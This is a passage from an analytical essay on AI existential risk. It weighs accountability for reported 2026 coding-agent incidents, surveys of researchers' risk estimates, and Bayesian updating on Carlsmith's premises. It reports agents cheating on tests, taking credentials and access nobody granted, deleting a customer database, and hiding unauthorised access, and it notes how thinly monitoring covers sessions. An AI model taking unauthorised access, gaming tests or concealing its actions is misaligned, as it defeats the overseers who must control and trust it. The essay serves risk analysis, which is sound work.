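A narrower version of the objection concerns blame. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on how the models behaved, instead of what managers decided, may end up helping OpenAI defend itself. Much about the July attack supports their argument, including the warnings that OpenAI failed to act on.

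Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objects to the podcaster's popular retelling of the same events, which described "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that the account was dangerously misleading. Seth still accepted that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and that companies need much better tests and sandboxes.

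These critics are right that dramatic language can hide ordinary negligence, but one can blame the company and still accept that its agents were misaligned. The owner of a dog that bites is responsible for it, and the dog's temperament helps to show what precautions the owner should have taken. Kapoor and Narayanan, for example, want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and also accept that controlling those agents will remain difficult. Alarm about rogue agents hasn't stopped officials from scrutinizing the company either. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were making inquiries, though Nguyen and colleagues complain that much of the public language around these inquiries repeats the same framing.

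Coding agents weaken the contrast between present and future harms, because some precautions help with both. An agent trying to start a rogue deployment could exploit the same sort of token with excessive permissions that let an ordinary coding agent delete PocketOS's database. A company that limits what its tokens can do protects its customers now and makes a later loss of control less likely.

The two concerns conflict more directly when the remedy is a ban. Persuasion's article, a reply to a call for a treaty against superintelligence, argues that such a ban could deprive humanity of useful defences, such as vaccines against engineered viruses. That loss could be large, although the long medical trials Narayanan describes mean a vaccine might arrive well after the virus. A ban on superintelligence would also not have helped PocketOS.

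## How much should this evidence change an estimate of the risk?

The evidence from coding agents should change most people's estimates only a little. By now, both those who worry about catastrophe and those who don't should expect an agent to cheat on a test or take a password it wasn't given, so seeing this happen does little to show who is right. Someone who had thought such behaviour very unlikely has more reason to reconsider.

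A person's estimate after considering this evidence also depends on their estimate beforehand, and published estimates of the risk range from well under 1% to near certainty.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 people answered, 15% of those the researchers reached. Some were asked, in one of three wordings, how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026.

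| Date of answers | What the question named as the cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| October 2023 | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| October 2023 | Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| December 2024 | Future AI advances | 10% | 18.3% |

The last row comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and analysed 1,580 responses. The median for the first wording doubled between the surveys, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of them change their answers.

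Both surveys came before the break-ins of 2026, so they can't show how those events affected researchers' estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In December 2024, 34% had told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The higher share may reflect growing alarm, but the questions differed, and a person can want to slow down without thinking catastrophe has become more likely.

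AI researchers know the technology, but few have special skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compares experts with superforecasters, people who have predicted other events unusually well. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. It is hard to say which group to trust more. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within a few years, and some experts chose to study AI risk because it already worried them.

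### Why wording and selection matter

The second wording in the table describes one way for the first to come true, since people can lose control of AI only if AI advances. The second outcome therefore can't be more probable than the first, yet people who were asked about it gave higher estimates. Naming a particular cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

The wording of a question can change estimates far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower numbers. AI researchers' estimates might vary less, since they are used to working with probabilities, but Grace and colleagues don't rule out a similar effect on their own results.

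The surveys' question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so 10% is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe could kill billions without causing extinction, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors.

Researchers can seem much less worried when they are asked a different sort of question. Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The two results are compatible, because someone can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

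Who answers a survey can affect the result as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked nearly the same question of people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject at Harvard. Their median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey. The surveys were more than two years apart, and the Harvard question offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, but much of the difference probably reflects who chose to attend.

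AI Impacts tried to avoid this problem by describing its survey only vaguely in the invitations. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about characteristics such as where people studied, but less so about opinions, because nobody can check the opinions of those who didn't answer. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used to find researchers.

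Interviews with company staff have a selection problem. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and another at no less than 10%. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

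*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the median answer of 241 language models, which matches the median from the researchers surveyed in December 2024. The models probably learned the figure from text about such surveys, so their agreement adds almost no evidence about the risk.

### Changing one premise of six

Carlsmith estimates the risk by multiplying six probabilities, so one can ask which of them the evidence should change. They range from the probability that capable planning systems will be feasible to the probability that humanity's permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and their product is about 5.1%.

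Suppose the incidents of 2026 lead someone to raise the probability of the third premise, that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek unintended power, from 40% to 60%. The product of the six probabilities would then rise to 7.7%. Even certainty about the third premise would raise the product only to 12.8%, because the other five would still have to be true.

This calculation changes only one of the probabilities, which is often a mistake. Carlsmith accounts for dependence between the premises by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true, but a single piece of evidence can still change several of these estimates.

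For example, suppose alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability, and a catastrophe requires three failures. If alignment is hard, each failure has an 80% chance. If it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Each failure then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying three of those gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

because the failures tend to happen together. Now suppose new evidence raises the chance that alignment is hard to 75%. The correct answer becomes about 39%. Somebody who started from the right 26% but updated only the first failure, from 50% to 65%, would get 34%, because the evidence also makes the other two failures more likely.

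Evidence that makes one premise more likely can also make another less likely. Carlsmith's fifth premise is that power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone. If the July attack frightened companies into guarding their models much better, that premise became less likely. Lowering its probability from 40% to about 27% would cancel the effect of raising the third premise to 60%.

Carlsmith himself raises a more basic criticism, that long chains of premises produce low estimates because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If six premises each have a 95% chance of being true but a cautious person gives each one 85%, the product falls from 74% to 38%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The chain also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as misuse, and their risk would have to be added.

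Multiplying probabilities can also produce a high estimate of the risk if the steps are those needed for safety. Suppose humanity is safe only if four things all go right, and each has an 80% chance. The chance that all four go right is 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of disaster. Someone who accepts both this calculation and one that gives a low risk has contradicted herself and needs to revise some of the numbers. Trying both can therefore expose mistakes. Multiplication is still worth using, because a vivid story with many steps usually seems more probable than it is. Carlsmith's calculation, which gives 5%, is more useful for showing where people disagree than as a forecast.

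### What an agent's overreach is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

All the probabilities in the following example are invented, apart from Carlsmith's 40% for his third premise. The evidence is that, during a year of testing, at least one agent takes access that nobody gave it. If the premise is true, suppose the chance of seeing this is 95%. If the premise is false, suppose it is 85%, since agents that learned to pass tests at any cost would take forbidden shortcuts even in a world where better training could easily cure the habit. Then

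new odds = (0.40 / 0.60) × (0.95 / 0.85) ≈ 0.75

which is a probability of about 43%. The estimate of catastrophe goes from 5.1% to 5.5%. The behaviour may be alarming and may justify immediate repairs, but it barely changes the estimate because both views predicted it.

Evidence that only one view predicts should change the estimate much more. Suppose researchers let agents continue after giving them a passing score, and check whether any keeps its unauthorised access and hides it. If the chance of finding such an agent is 20% when the premise is true and 4% when it is false, finding one raises the probability of the premise to 77% and the overall estimate to 9.9%. Finding none lowers them to 36% and 4.6%.

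How much the July attack should change anyone's mind therefore depends on what they expected. In the 2023 survey, 82% of researchers thought it likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and agents that cheat on a hacking test are a good example. But the median researcher gave only one of the question's 11 traits, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. People who doubted that trait have more reason to reconsider after agents collected credentials they didn't need for their task, although gaining access to pass a test is a weak form of power-seeking.

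Readers can also easily count the same evidence several times. Ten independent incidents, each as informative as the first example, would together raise the probability of the premise from 40% to about 67%. But Anthropic's four break-ins came from exercises by one contractor, and the agents in the July attack shared messages. The first few such incidents provided most of the evidence that incidents of this kind can give about the premise.

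### Millions of uneventful sessions

The same reasoning applies to evidence that seems reassuring, such as the enormous number of tasks that coding agents complete without doing anything worse than writing a bug.

This is strong evidence against frequent sabotage, but much weaker evidence against rare sabotage. If agents deliberately sabotaged one session in a thousand, a million sessions would contain about 1,000 cases, and somebody would surely have noticed. But if n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A million clean sessions would therefore still be consistent with a rate of up to about three failures per million. At 50 million sessions a week, the lower estimate for Anthropic's main internal platform, that rate would mean 150 failures a week.

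Even this assumes that someone checked the million sessions. People read about 50 of that platform's transcripts a week for signs of danger, so "uneventful" mostly means that no automated monitor flagged anything and no user complained.

Clean sessions also barely change the probability of Carlsmith's third premise, because an agent repairing a shop's payment form has little to gain from seizing power, whatever its goals are. Suppose that, if the premise were true, only one session in 100 million would go visibly wrong. The chance of a million clean sessions would then be 99% if the premise were true and nearly 100% if it were false, so observing them would lower the premise's probability from 40% to 39.8%. A much larger record would matter more, since a billion carefully checked clean sessions would be strong evidence against that particular failure rate.

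No number of sessions with today's models can show what a much more capable model would do with far wider access. A clean record is better evidence about later systems if it continues as models improve and companies give them more authority, because it then covers conditions closer to those in which a catastrophe could happen.

Somebody can consistently be relaxed about present models and very worried about future ones. According to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%, but he also says that the risk from currently available models is low. Years of coding work without incident would support his view of current models much more than they would count against his extinction estimate.

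### Why concerned and sceptical forecasters stay apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for evidence that would narrow the disagreement between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute chose people who strongly disagreed, so these figures don't represent experts or forecasters in general.

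The participants discussed the subject at length, and neither group moved much towards the other. They then looked for the questions that would change their minds the most and could be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, gain resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

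The groups' estimates were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40% when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, including a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be over how soon AI could do such damage and how well people would respond. A coding agent's behaviour this year can't settle either question. The study included only 22 people, so it can't establish this for everyone, and it took place before agents did most of the programming at AI companies.

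By Bayes' rule, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% would move to 20% only if she saw evidence about 200 times as likely on the concerned view as on her own, because the odds at 20% are about 200 times the odds at 0.12%. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each about 1.7 times as likely on the concerned view, would have the same effect.

Strong evidence might widen the gap between the groups in percentage points. If both groups saw something they agreed was five times as likely if the concerned view is right as if it is wrong, the sceptics should go from 0.12% to 0.6% and the concerned group from 20% to 56%. Both would have responded correctly to the evidence, so continued disagreement after the incidents of 2026 doesn't by itself show that either side is ignoring those incidents.
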